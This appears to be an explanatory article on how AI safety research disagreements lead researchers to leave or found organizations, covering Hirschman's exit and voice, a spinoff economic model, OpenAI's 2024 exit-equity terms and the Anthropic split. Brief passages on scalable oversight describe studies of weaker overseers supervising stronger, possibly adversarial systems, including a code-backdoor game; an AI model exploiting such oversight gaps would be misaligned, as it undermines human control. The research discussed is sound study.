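# Leaving and founding new organizations as a way to settle research disagreements in AI safety

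## Research agendas and the choice between arguing and leaving

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems, especially future ones more capable than people, from causing serious unintended harm. They work in commercial laboratories, nonprofit institutes and universities, and some work alone. They disagree about which research would help, and several of their sharpest disagreements have ended with someone leaving an organization, without either side persuading the other.

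Three organizations recur in this history. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started in 2000 and spent much of its existence on mathematical work about hypothetical advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021.

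### What a research agenda is

A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that a group pursues because it shares a view of what will make AI safe. This shared view distinguishes an agenda from a list of topics. Other sources use the term differently. LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, a wiki page on a forum where much of the field's debate takes place, applies it to any areas that people work on or think others should work on. Horta and Santos (2016), who study academic research in general, apply it to individual scholars, whose agendas reflect the preferences, strategies, influences and goals behind their choice of topics.

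Three examples show the range of AI safety research agendas. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the components inside a neural network do and how they produce its behavior. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed reasoning systems are and how to make them safe.

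Even the boundaries between research agendas are a matter of taste. The *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher, classes both debate and weak-to-strong generalization (using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one) as scalable oversight. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, puts both under "Make AI solve it". The survey's compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter reported apparently invented titles in one section, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as a record of results.

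The three agendas rest on different guesses about where the danger lies. Researchers who work on scalable oversight usually expect developers to keep training systems much as they do now, and worry that human feedback will become unreliable once people cannot tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one. Many interpretability researchers doubt that behavior alone will ever be enough evidence of safety, since a system could behave well under test for reasons that would not hold later. Many in agent foundations think both efforts skip an earlier problem, because nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean for a powerful reasoning system to have safe goals. A researcher can hold all three worries at once, but an organization has limited staff and computing power and eventually has to rank them.

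In most sciences, the discipline does part of that ranking. Horta and Santos (2020), in *The Multidimensional Research Agendas Inventory—Revised (MDRAI-R)*, used a survey of more than 12,000 researchers to build a questionnaire on what shapes researchers' agendas. Reviewing earlier work, they note that scientific and engineering communities tend to decide collectively which questions are significant, while personal interest counts for more in the social sciences and humanities. AI safety fits neither description well. Its methods come mostly from computer science and mathematics, but *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* describes a field that has no agreed account of the problem and has grown up around particular researchers and organizations who formulate it very differently.

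So the organization gives a researcher's post its purpose, as a discipline does in other fields. A safety researcher who loses an argument about the agenda may find that their post no longer has a purpose, whereas a physicist who loses an argument about string theory still has a place in a physics department.

### Why results seldom settle the matter

These disagreements can last for years, mainly because the systems of most concern do not exist yet. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that could outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. They acknowledged that researchers had no systems with broadly superhuman abilities to experiment on. They therefore chose tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI models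 fail, so that the specialists' answers provide a check. In a first trial, participants used an unreliable chat assistant to answer exam-style questions from many subjects and timed reading-comprehension questions. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

That result is encouraging but leaves plenty of room for skepticism. The assistant was unreliable, but it was not working against its users, and somebody already knew the right answers. The agenda depends on whether oversight works when the assistant is working against its users and nobody knows the right answers, which this kind of experiment cannot test.

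Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how often a weaker overseer can successfully oversee a stronger system. They model oversight as a game between the two and give both sides Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. They then study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer at the next step. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a party game of hidden identities), 10.0 percent in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4 percent in a wargame. The rates fell further against stronger systems. An advocate of scalable oversight can cite the debate result to argue that the approach deserves far more work, while an opponent can cite the other three results against it. Both readings are consistent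 with the paper, and both assume that simple games are informative about systems nobody has built.

Four years after the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the two camps also have no public evidence from real use of these protocols. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

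The same difficulty arises outside oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, to AI agents would produce convincing work with undetected errors. It predicts that these errors would be harder to spot than those in human work, but human researchers already face the tasks behind them, such as drawing conclusions about alignment from experiments on a stand-in for it. A group that distrusts the stand-in has little reason to change its agenda in response to the results.

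*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research priorities in AI reliability and security. Their ratings diverged most on areas concerned with putting safety mechanisms in place, and less on areas concerned with evaluating risks. They also disagreed about several foundational areas, particularly about tractability, meaning the chance that effort will bring progress. Disagreements about tractability are hard to settle because one side can see ten years of slow progress as a dead end, while the other sees a hard problem that never had enough people working on it.

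Researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an explanatory page on agent foundations, defines it as lacking a generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods, but adds that people broadly agree on the cluster of problems that need one. *Disagreements about alignment* points out that the prefix "pre-" implies today's core disagreements will eventually clear up. The newcomer's guide mentions a gloomier view that the field may never converge on a single paradigm. If so, a researcher in the minority gains little by waiting for evidence to settle the disagreement.

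### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the standard terms for these alternatives in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, organization or state they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Voice means trying to bring about change from within, by argument, complaint or collective pressure. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

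Exit and voice overlap more than their definitions suggest. According to a summary of *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* on a Tufts University site, leaving can itself signal dissatisfaction and so prompt a group to change. Leaving also ends a person's complicity in what the group does, which matters to someone who thinks their employer is building something dangerous. Voice is often more difficult and stressful than exit, according to the same summary.

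Suppose a researcher at a large laboratory believes that interpretability is the most useful work its safety staff could do, but managers put nearly the whole safety budget into scalable oversight. Voice would mean writing a memo, asking for a share of the computing power, running a small pilot to win colleagues over, and perhaps getting several of them to argue for interpretability together. Exit would mean taking the work elsewhere. Loyalty might come from friendships or a belief that the laboratory, despite its faults, is more careful than its rivals.

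The researcher might also do none of these things, and instead give in or continue the favored project on the side. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* criticizes Hirschman's analysis because his three terms do not cover everything people do. It also criticizes him for introducing loyalty late in the book and treating it mostly as a brake on leaving, when it could be a response of its own. That criticism has some force for research organizations, where a person may stay and work on the majority's agenda in good faith while still thinking it second best.

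Hirschman's scheme needs some adjustment to fit a laboratory. In *Hirschman and Voice*, Allen, Wilkinson and colleagues (2014) point out that he wrote largely about customers in competitive markets and members of organizations such as clubs, and did not use voice to explain how employees behave inside firms. They argue that power needs closer attention in employment. A customer risks very little by complaining, but a researcher has to complain to the people who set salaries, allot computing power and decide what the laboratory publishes.

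The idea of decline also fits badly. Hirschman's dissatisfied customers complain about a fault that management would, in principle, also recognize. In a disagreement over research agendas, the laboratory may be competently doing what it set out to do, and its managers may have listened to the case for interpretability and found it weak. Researchers who choose voice then have to change their managers' minds, which is harder than pointing out a fault, and the evidence is open to interpretation by both sides. They can fail even if nobody has behaved badly. Exit then starts to look reasonable, even if, as Hirschman warned, losing the most vocal members weakens voice for everyone who stays.

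### What the disagreement is about

Public accounts of departures often merge three kinds of disagreement: which research to do, how to run or finance the organization, and whether its leaders deserve trust. Disagreements about running or financing it may concern whether to take investors' money, sell products, or give the board real power over executives.

Only the first of these is strictly a disagreement about research agendas. A researcher who thinks that scalable oversight cannot work would still want to do something else at a laboratory with an ideal board, no commercial pressure and leaders everyone trusts. Two colleagues can also agree on every experiment for the next five years and fall out over whether to accept money from a large technology company.

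Disagreements about money, trust and research are hard to separate in accounts of why people left. Commercial pressure affects which projects get staff, so an argument about money can turn into one about research within a few months. Mistrust rules out the obvious compromise, because an offer of computing power for a minority project only helps if people trust the person making it. Leavers also choose what to say in public, and "we had different research priorities" is more polite than "I stopped believing the chief executive". A resignation statement is therefore rather weak evidence of which disagreement caused the departure, and in many cases the person who wrote it may not be sure either.

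Researchers who leave an organization over its research agenda will, given the means, work on something it would not support, which gives the field another approach. Those who leave over finance or trust may continue the same agenda elsewhere, which could be valuable for other reasons but does not add an approach.

### Where leavers go

Some people who leave an organization start a new one in the same field. The new organization is called a spin-off, and the one they left is the parent organization. In business, "spin-off" often suggests a friendly separation that the parent arranged, but here it also covers organizations founded without the parent's consent. Founders set the agenda, but they also have to raise money and hire staff, and in time some people in the new organization will disagree with them.

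Joining another organization is quicker than founding one, and the new employer may already have the computing power and colleagues that the agenda needs. But the researcher then depends on the new managers' continued support for the work. If the new employer was already committed to the same agenda, the move brings like-minded people together without starting a new line of research.

Researchers who work independently, on grants or savings, have no manager, but they also lose most of their resources. The inventory by Horta and Santos includes tolerance of low funding, which is a researcher's willingness to pursue an agenda with little or no money. Agendas differ in how much of this tolerance they require. A mathematician in agent foundations can make a lot of progress with a whiteboard, but someone who wants to test oversight of the most capable models needs access to those models.

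When people leave over the agenda, all of these routes sort researchers by what they believe, which tends to increase both in-house conformity and field-level pluralism. In-house conformity means that the members of one organization hold similar views on which research is worth doing. Field-level pluralism means that people across the field seriously pursue several distinct research agendas, regardless of how much variety there is inside each organization.

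Suppose a laboratory employs ten safety researchers, seven of whom favor one agenda and three another, and gives all its resources to the majority's agenda. If the three leave and find funding, the laboratory becomes more uniform in opinion, but the field gains active work on the minority's agenda. If they leave and find no funding, the laboratory becomes just as uniform and the field gains nothing. Either way, the seven lose the three colleagues most likely to tell them they are wrong, and their own work may be worse for it.

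## When a disagreement is large enough to make someone leave

Many researchers think their organization has its priorities slightly wrong and stay anyway. They leave only when the disagreement matters more to them than what they would lose by leaving. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, the economists Klepper and Thompson (2009) modeled that comparison mathematically to explain why engineers and managers so often quit established firms to found competitors. They had carmakers and chip companies in mind, but the model applies to any group that has to choose one course of action without knowing which is best.

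### The gap and the cost

Suppose a single number, θ (theta), represents the best strategy, and nobody knows what it is. An organization that adopts strategy x is then worth

A − (θ − x)²

where A is its value if it gets the strategy exactly right. Because of the square, being twice as far off costs four times as much. For a laboratory, x could be a position on a scale between two research agendas, such as how far the safety budget leans towards interpretability and away from scalable oversight. Real agendas differ in more than one dimension, but one is enough to show the mechanism.

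Each member has a best guess at θ, but the organization can follow only one strategy. Klepper and Thompson assume that this strategy, x, is an average of the members' guesses, weighted by each member's influence. A member whose guess is g expects x to be worse than their own strategy by (g − x)². The member leaves to found a new firm as soon as (g − x)² reaches k, the cost of organizing one.

For example, an organization might have five people, four of whom believe the best strategy is 2 and one of whom believes it is 8. With equal weights of 0.2 each, the organization adopts 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which nobody thinks is best. The dissenter's squared distance from that strategy is 4.8² = 23.04. If k is 20, the dissenter leaves and founds an organization at 8, while the remaining four move to 2, so both organizations follow the strategy their members believe in. If k is 30, the dissenter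 stays, and an outsider sees a single organization at 3.2.

The dissenter would also have stayed if given more influence. With a weight of 0.6 for the dissenter and 0.1 for each of the others, the organization adopts 5.6, and the dissenter's squared gap shrinks to 5.76. Nobody's views have changed, but the four colleagues are less happy because their squared gap has risen from 1.44 to 12.96. At a k of 20, any weight for the dissenter between about 0.26 and 0.74 keeps all five together. Compromise is harder to sustain when k is lower and leaving is easier. If k were 9 or less, no division of influence would keep all five together, because even a strategy halfway between the two views is 3 away from each, a squared gap of 9.

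The dissenter leaves whatever the true value of θ is. They leave if the best strategy is 8 and they were right, but also if it is 3, in which case the compromise at 3.2 was nearly perfect and both successors are worse.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for laboratories. It ignores the value of waiting, although a member who stays a little longer may see the gap narrow. It also assumes that people report their beliefs honestly. In the example, a dissenter who believed 8 could claim 32, which would pull the equally weighted average to 8. Colleagues who suspected this would discount whatever the dissenter told them.

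### Why honest colleagues still disagree

In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people who start with the same beliefs and keep telling each other their current estimates will, under general conditions, arrive at the same estimate. Each estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it, so everyone ends up using the same evidence. Honest colleagues who started with the same beliefs would therefore resolve their disagreement this way, and nobody would leave over it.

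Klepper and Thompson avoid this result by assuming that in some firms one member is better informed than the others, who believe that everybody's information is equally good. The better-informed member starts with a more precise estimate of θ and later receives more accurate evidence about it.

The five people in the example could have reached their beliefs by each measuring θ once and sharing the results, if we ignore what they believed at the start. Four of them get 0 and the fifth gets 10. The four treat all five measurements as equally reliable and take the average, which is 2. The fifth knows that their own measurement has a typical error only a quarter the size of the others', so standard statistical weighting counts it 16 times as heavily and gives (16 × 10) ÷ (16 + 4) = 8. The two sides still disagree even though everyone has heard all the evidence and nobody has lied.

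Two people arguing over a research agenda often know the same published experiments, for example on scalable oversight, and differ only in how much each result should count. A researcher with years of experience in a method may be right to trust her own reading of its results, but colleagues without that experience can't independently check it. They may reasonably wonder whether she is better informed or just attached to her own work.

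The model also assumes that a firm's founders start out like-minded and that all disagreement develops later. But AI safety researchers often start working together with quite different views of where the danger lies. Colleagues who start from different beliefs can go on disagreeing even if they trust each other's evidence completely.

### What happened in other industries

Klepper and Thompson collected five regularities from studies of cars, semiconductors, lasers, disk drives, law firms and several other industries:

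- Spin-offs become more likely as a firm ages, up to about 14 years, and then less likely.
- They are more common around the time of a takeover or a change of chief executive, especially when the buyer or the new executive comes from outside.
- Better-performing firms produce more spin-offs.
- Better-performing firms also produce better-performing spin-offs.
- Spin-offs do better than other start-ups, and at least as well as companies that expand from a related industry.

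Not every industry fits every pattern. Disk drives and tires, for instance, did not show the rise and fall with age.

Fairchild Semiconductor, Silicon Valley's first great company, illustrates most of these reasons for leaving. Eight employees of the transistor pioneer William Shockley founded it in 1957 after a dispute that was partly about silicon transistors. Fairchild co-invented the integrated circuit, but its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the circuit's full potential, and in 1961 two groups left to found Amelco and Signetics. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National Semiconductor in 1967, frustrated by a lack of recognition and meager stock options. A year later Moore left with Robert Noyce to found Intel, after tensions with Fairchild's distant owner and repeated failures to bring new products to market. In 1969 the head of marketing, Jerry Sanders, founded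 AMD after clashing with a chief executive whom Fairchild had hired from Motorola.

Fairchild produced 24 spin-offs. National and Intel, two of the most successful, produced nine and six of their own. People left for mixed reasons, as they do in AI safety. Amelco and Signetics came out of a disagreement about technology, whereas Sporck's complaints were largely about recognition and pay.

The model explains the effect of takeovers and new executives even if nobody changes their mind. If a new owner cuts the dissenter's weight in the example from 0.6 to 0.2, the squared gap rises from 5.76 to 23.04, and a person who was content to stay now has reason to leave. In the model, parent firms do well because the better-informed member improves their decisions before leaving. The rise and fall with age comes from learning. Members begin in agreement, drift apart as they receive different evidence,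 and all come close to θ once they have enough of it.

In Klepper and Thompson's case studies, the employer often knew about the departing employee's idea and had turned it down. These cases mostly count against other economists' suggestion that employees leave because they have made a valuable discovery and fear that their employer would take it without rewarding them. For example, a manager at the laser company Spectra-Physics had worked on miniaturizing a laser used in scanners. When the company chose not to pursue the idea, he left to found Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) also cites growing evidence that employees often disclose their ideas and found firms when the employer is not interested.

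The case studies may be biased because they draw on historical accounts and the founders' own testimony, and they concentrate on the leading spin-offs. Successful founders have good reason to remember their former bosses as short-sighted. Engineers who left over a bad idea and went bankrupt are much less likely to appear in the case studies.

### Leaving to continue the old work

Klepper and Thompson's dissenters usually want to try something new. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, extended the idea to people who want to continue with something old. In their model, a team of managers uses one technology and considers switching to another of uncertain value. Some people leave because they want the new technology and the firm does not adopt it. Others leave because the firm switches and they disagree strongly enough to invest in continuing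 with the old technology elsewhere.

Omnichrome, one of the laser firms, fits the second description. Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical employees founded Omnichrome to keep making them.

A researcher can also become a dissenter because their colleagues change their minds, which is a different experience from championing a new idea. Suppose all five members of an organization have worked at 2 for years, and then four of them come to believe 8. With equal weights, the organization moves to 6.8, and the fifth member has the same squared gap of 23.04 as the dissenter in the first example. Researchers can end up in this position when an organization drops a line of work they still believe in, as happened when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team.

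This kind of departure preserves variety in the field but does not add to it. If the person who leaves finds support, work continues on an agenda that would otherwise have been pursued in one fewer place.

### What leaving costs in AI safety

In the model, k is a single number. In AI safety it depends heavily on the agenda and on who is leaving.

Computing power is the most obvious reason for the difference. Someone who experiments on the most capable models has to find new machines and new access to those models after leaving, whereas a mathematician in agent foundations needs neither. A disagreement large enough to make the mathematician leave may therefore not be enough to make the experimentalist leave. Departures will tend to add cheap research agendas to the field more readily than expensive ones, regardless of merit.

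Researchers who leave to pursue expensive agendas need outside money, as Anthropic's founders did. Klepper and Thompson found that founders in cars and semiconductors could rarely finance their own firms, and relied on suppliers, customers, relatives, industry executives and, in semiconductors, venture capitalists. In their account, a spin-off requires someone outside the firm who can judge the idea better than its managers did. For a safety nonprofit, that person is usually a philanthropic funder who already takes the agenda seriously. Venture investors don't have to share the founders' view of what makes AI safe, but they must expect a return, which favors organizations with something to sell. Even a researcher with a good idea faces a very high k if the agenda appeals to neither kind of funder.

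Joining an existing organization avoids most of these costs. The model does not include that option, but it is easy to add. If the dissenter at 8 moves from the organization at 3.2 to a laboratory at 6, the squared gap falls by 19.04, from 23.04 to 4, so the move is worthwhile at any cost below 19.04. Someone with a job offer can meet that condition much more easily than someone who has to found an organization.

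Pay also affects the decision to leave. Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. An employee who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested. According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a technology employee's compensation, and people accept lower starting salaries in exchange for it. Leaving a fast-growing company halfway through vesting can therefore be very expensive.

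OpenAI's exit terms also put employees' vested equity at risk. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper, as quoted in Willison (2024), reported in Vox that she had seen the company's exit agreement. It forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

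OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He also said he had not known about the provision and should have, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. His signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause, and what he knew remained in dispute. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher by then at Anthropic, had alleged in a court declaration that Altman lied to employees about how much he knew of company practices.

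OpenAI gave way within a week of the first report. Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contract on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also remove the language from its exit paperwork and release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress. Employees had been raising concerns since the Vox report, and their complaints, with help from the press, reduced what people stood to lose by leaving.

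One former employee wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong page where former employees described their situations, that even after the release they still seemed bound not to mention that the agreement had existed. They asked the company's human resources department for permission to talk about it, and got it.

It is hard to say how many people the old terms kept at OpenAI. The terms could deter only people who knew about them before leaving, and a secrecy clause barred former employees from warning current ones. Another former employee on the same page, who had moved to work connected with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had sold all their equity to avoid a conflict of interest. They were fairly sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take it back. Someone else had left before any of their equity vested, so they had none to lose.

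The terms probably had more effect on what people said after leaving. Anyone who signed kept the money but gave up the right to criticize. This removed much of the signal that, in Hirschman's account, an organization can get from a departure. The rest of the field would then learn that a safety researcher had left, but not what the disagreement was about.

### Whether the people who leave are right

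In Klepper and Thompson's model, better-informed dissenters start better firms than the ones they leave. The economists admit that this result is "virtually built into the model", since they assumed the dissenters had better information.

Four years earlier, in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, Klepper and Thompson (2005) had instead assumed that everyone's evidence is equally good but that each person gives their own too much weight, a tendency they called solipsism. If the fifth person in the five-measurement example counts their own measurement 16 times as heavily for no good reason, they still arrive at 8, and at a k of 20 they still leave. But if the measurements are equally reliable, the best estimate is 2 and the new organization is a mistake, even though this departure looks the same from outside as one in which the extra weight was justified.

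Under this assumption, spin-offs do worse than their parents on average, and Klepper and Thompson found some support for this in the American car industry. After 20 years, 9 percent of spin-offs were still making cars, compared with 26 percent of their parents. After 40 years, the figures were 3 and 11 percent. Part of the parents' lead is automatic, because a firm has to survive for a while before anyone can leave it to found another. Klepper and Thompson expected the lead to disappear among older firms if the two groups were equally good. It did not, though they acknowledged that there were no doubt many other reasons for the difference. The 2005 model also predicted that better firms would produce fewer spin-offs, but the evidence shows that they produce more.

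The industrial evidence does not establish that people who leave over a disagreement are usually right, but it suggests they are more likely to be right when the people who overruled them know less about the subject. People with little relevant background judged several of the rejected ideas in the case studies. One was Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little manufacturing experience who controlled the early carmaker Olds Motor Works. A safety researcher overruled by a product executive might plausibly claim to be better informed. That claim is weaker when the disagreement is with safety researchers of similar experience, as it often is in arguments between research agendas.

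In the 2005 model, high exit costs help a little by discouraging ill-founded departures. People have to be more confident in their beliefs to leave, and the spin-offs' disadvantage shrinks as the exit cost, k, rises. In AI safety, though, k depends so much on money that a high k favors people with savings and agendas that funders like, at least as much as it favors well-founded confidence.

In industry, sales give a rough measure of who was right, because they are close to what both sides were arguing about. For example, engineers left disk-drive companies to make smaller drives that their employers had developed and then shelved, and customers eventually bought the smaller drives.

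Safety research has nothing comparable, because the systems in dispute do not exist yet. A spin-off can grow to ten times the size of its parent without showing that its founders were right about the research. If it sells AI models, it may grow because the models are good at writing code, whether or not its safety agenda is sound. If it is a nonprofit, it may grow because a large funder agreed with its founders from the start.

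Without a verdict, such disagreements are also likely to last longer. In the 2009 model, spin-offs become rare in older firms because members gradually learn what θ is. Klepper and Thompson concede that this requires θ to stay constant, which they call "surely a limiting feature". In AI safety, the problem changes with each generation of systems, and evidence about it arrives slowly. In their model, noisier evidence tends to delay a split but does not make it less likely to happen eventually. There is little reason to expect disagreements at an AI laboratory to fade as it ages, as they might at a carmaker.

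Spin-offs can be useful even if most of them are mistaken. Klepper and Thompson argued in 2005 that a spin-off lets its parent and the rest of the industry see what happens when somebody makes the choice they rejected. AI safety gets part of this benefit. If a new organization develops a better tool for examining the inside of a neural network, other researchers can test and adopt it, even if they think the organization's overall agenda is hopeless. But they still cannot observe whether that agenda would keep a far more capable system safe.

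## Founding a new laboratory: Anthropic's separation from OpenAI, 2020–2021

In late December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after four and a half years. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. By June 2021 the project had become Anthropic, a company with $124 million from investors and at least eleven former OpenAI employees.

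Two press investigations from 2026 supply most of the detail about why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, for an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker also had documents, including, according to Tech Brew, more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes their article at length in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei's notes are better evidence than memories because he wrote them at the time, but they give only one side.

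The people involved have a large stake in how the split is explained. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion. Hagey and Jin report that the brand strategy inside Anthropic is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. A founding story about safety helps that strategy, while a story about ambition and hurt feelings suits OpenAI better, though both could be true.

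### The quarrels at OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. In the fall of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser he had hired suggested that the laboratory could coordinate AI companies and eventually act as a link between them and the American government. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, saw a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be tantamount to treason, and considered quitting.

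Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about leaving, according to Farrow and Marantz. The adviser told them that Sam Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of causing a war. Brockman has since said he was not serious. By the adviser's account, the threat of leaving made employees' objections effective, and nobody had to leave.

Elon Musk, OpenAI's main financial backer until then, left early in 2018, and Altman took over as leader. Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him as leader if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed this understanding to Farrow and Marantz. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it, and Altman denied offering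 it in exchange for the top job. The understanding is well established, but the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it about Altman's honesty.

Everyone in the next dispute wanted to build language models, but they disagreed over who should do it. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, which later powered ChatGPT, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Amodei, then research director, wanted him to have no part in it. Amodei's sister Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman, and Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

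Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve this clause, and Altman agreed to them. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman denied the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and that Amodei then made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

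Holden Karnofsky, a board member and Daniela Amodei's husband, objected separately to OpenAI's plan to create a "capped-profit" company, owned by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. He thought the arrangement severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show that he voted against it, but OpenAI's minutes record an abstention.

Later in 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he emailed the board to say that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". In effect, Amodei had accepted a limit on what he could criticize in return for rank and recognition, though the wording is Altman's and Amodei might have described the bargain differently. The email is the clearest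 sign from before the split that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about which projects deserved backing, although Hagey and Jin do not name the projects.

The truce lasted a few months. Altman called both Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. He said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. According to Amodei's notes, Altman accused them of plotting a coup, but Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

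By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. She rebutted him point by point, and at one stage he offered to withdraw the review.

Towards the end of the year, a group formed around Dario Amodei to start a company. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

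At OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo describing two types of AI company. "Market" companies, in which he included OpenAI, expect to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company would do safety research and address AGI's dangers and opportunities. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Within weeks, he, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left OpenAI.

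### The reasons they gave

None of this appeared in the announcement. Altman said he looked forward to working with the new project, and Amodei told coworkers that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. Both had reasons to be polite, since OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year and Amodei's group was negotiating the terms of its exit through lawyers. But the same announcement put one OpenAI executive, Mira Murati, in charge of research, product and partnerships to integrate research, product and safety more closely, even as a group was leaving to do less product work.

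The first account of a dispute came five months later in the Financial Times. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the split, who could have been on either side. The New Yorker's later reporting on the merger clause has given the claim some documentary support.

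Amodei's public explanation has changed. In a March 2022 video interview, included in researcher Andy Matuschak's collection of early statements (Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*), he described a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety that his group was making inside a larger organization. He said they eventually decided they wanted an organization devoted entirely to that bet. He gave a similar answer on stage in July 2023, according to the transcript in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group believed, more strongly than most people at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not give them good values, and that the group's members trusted one another.

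By June 2026, Dario Amodei was talking mainly about distrust. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, he said the two sides had disagreed about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. In his view, it becomes hard to continue when you come to believe that someone is dishonest and that their values are not what they claim. He saw no point in arguing with someone whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust. He thought each side should pursue its own approach, and that the market and public opinion would judge.

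After five years of rivalry, he may remember the distrust as stronger than it was. He also heads a company that gains if the public thinks badly of OpenAI's leaders. But his notes suggest that he was being tactful in 2022 and 2023. According to Farrow and Marantz, he wrote in them, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

### How far it was a disagreement about research

Both sides wanted to scale up language models. Amodei's team led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and he pushed to make it as large as possible when some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. OpenAI continued to build larger models after he left. If the split had been over the value of scaling, the skeptics would have been the ones to leave.

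It is also hard to find a method of safety research that one side favored and the other rejected. In the announcement of Amodei's departure, Murati spoke of learning how to make models safer and "align them with human preferences", which Amodei's researchers had been working on for years. She expected to learn this partly by putting models into products.

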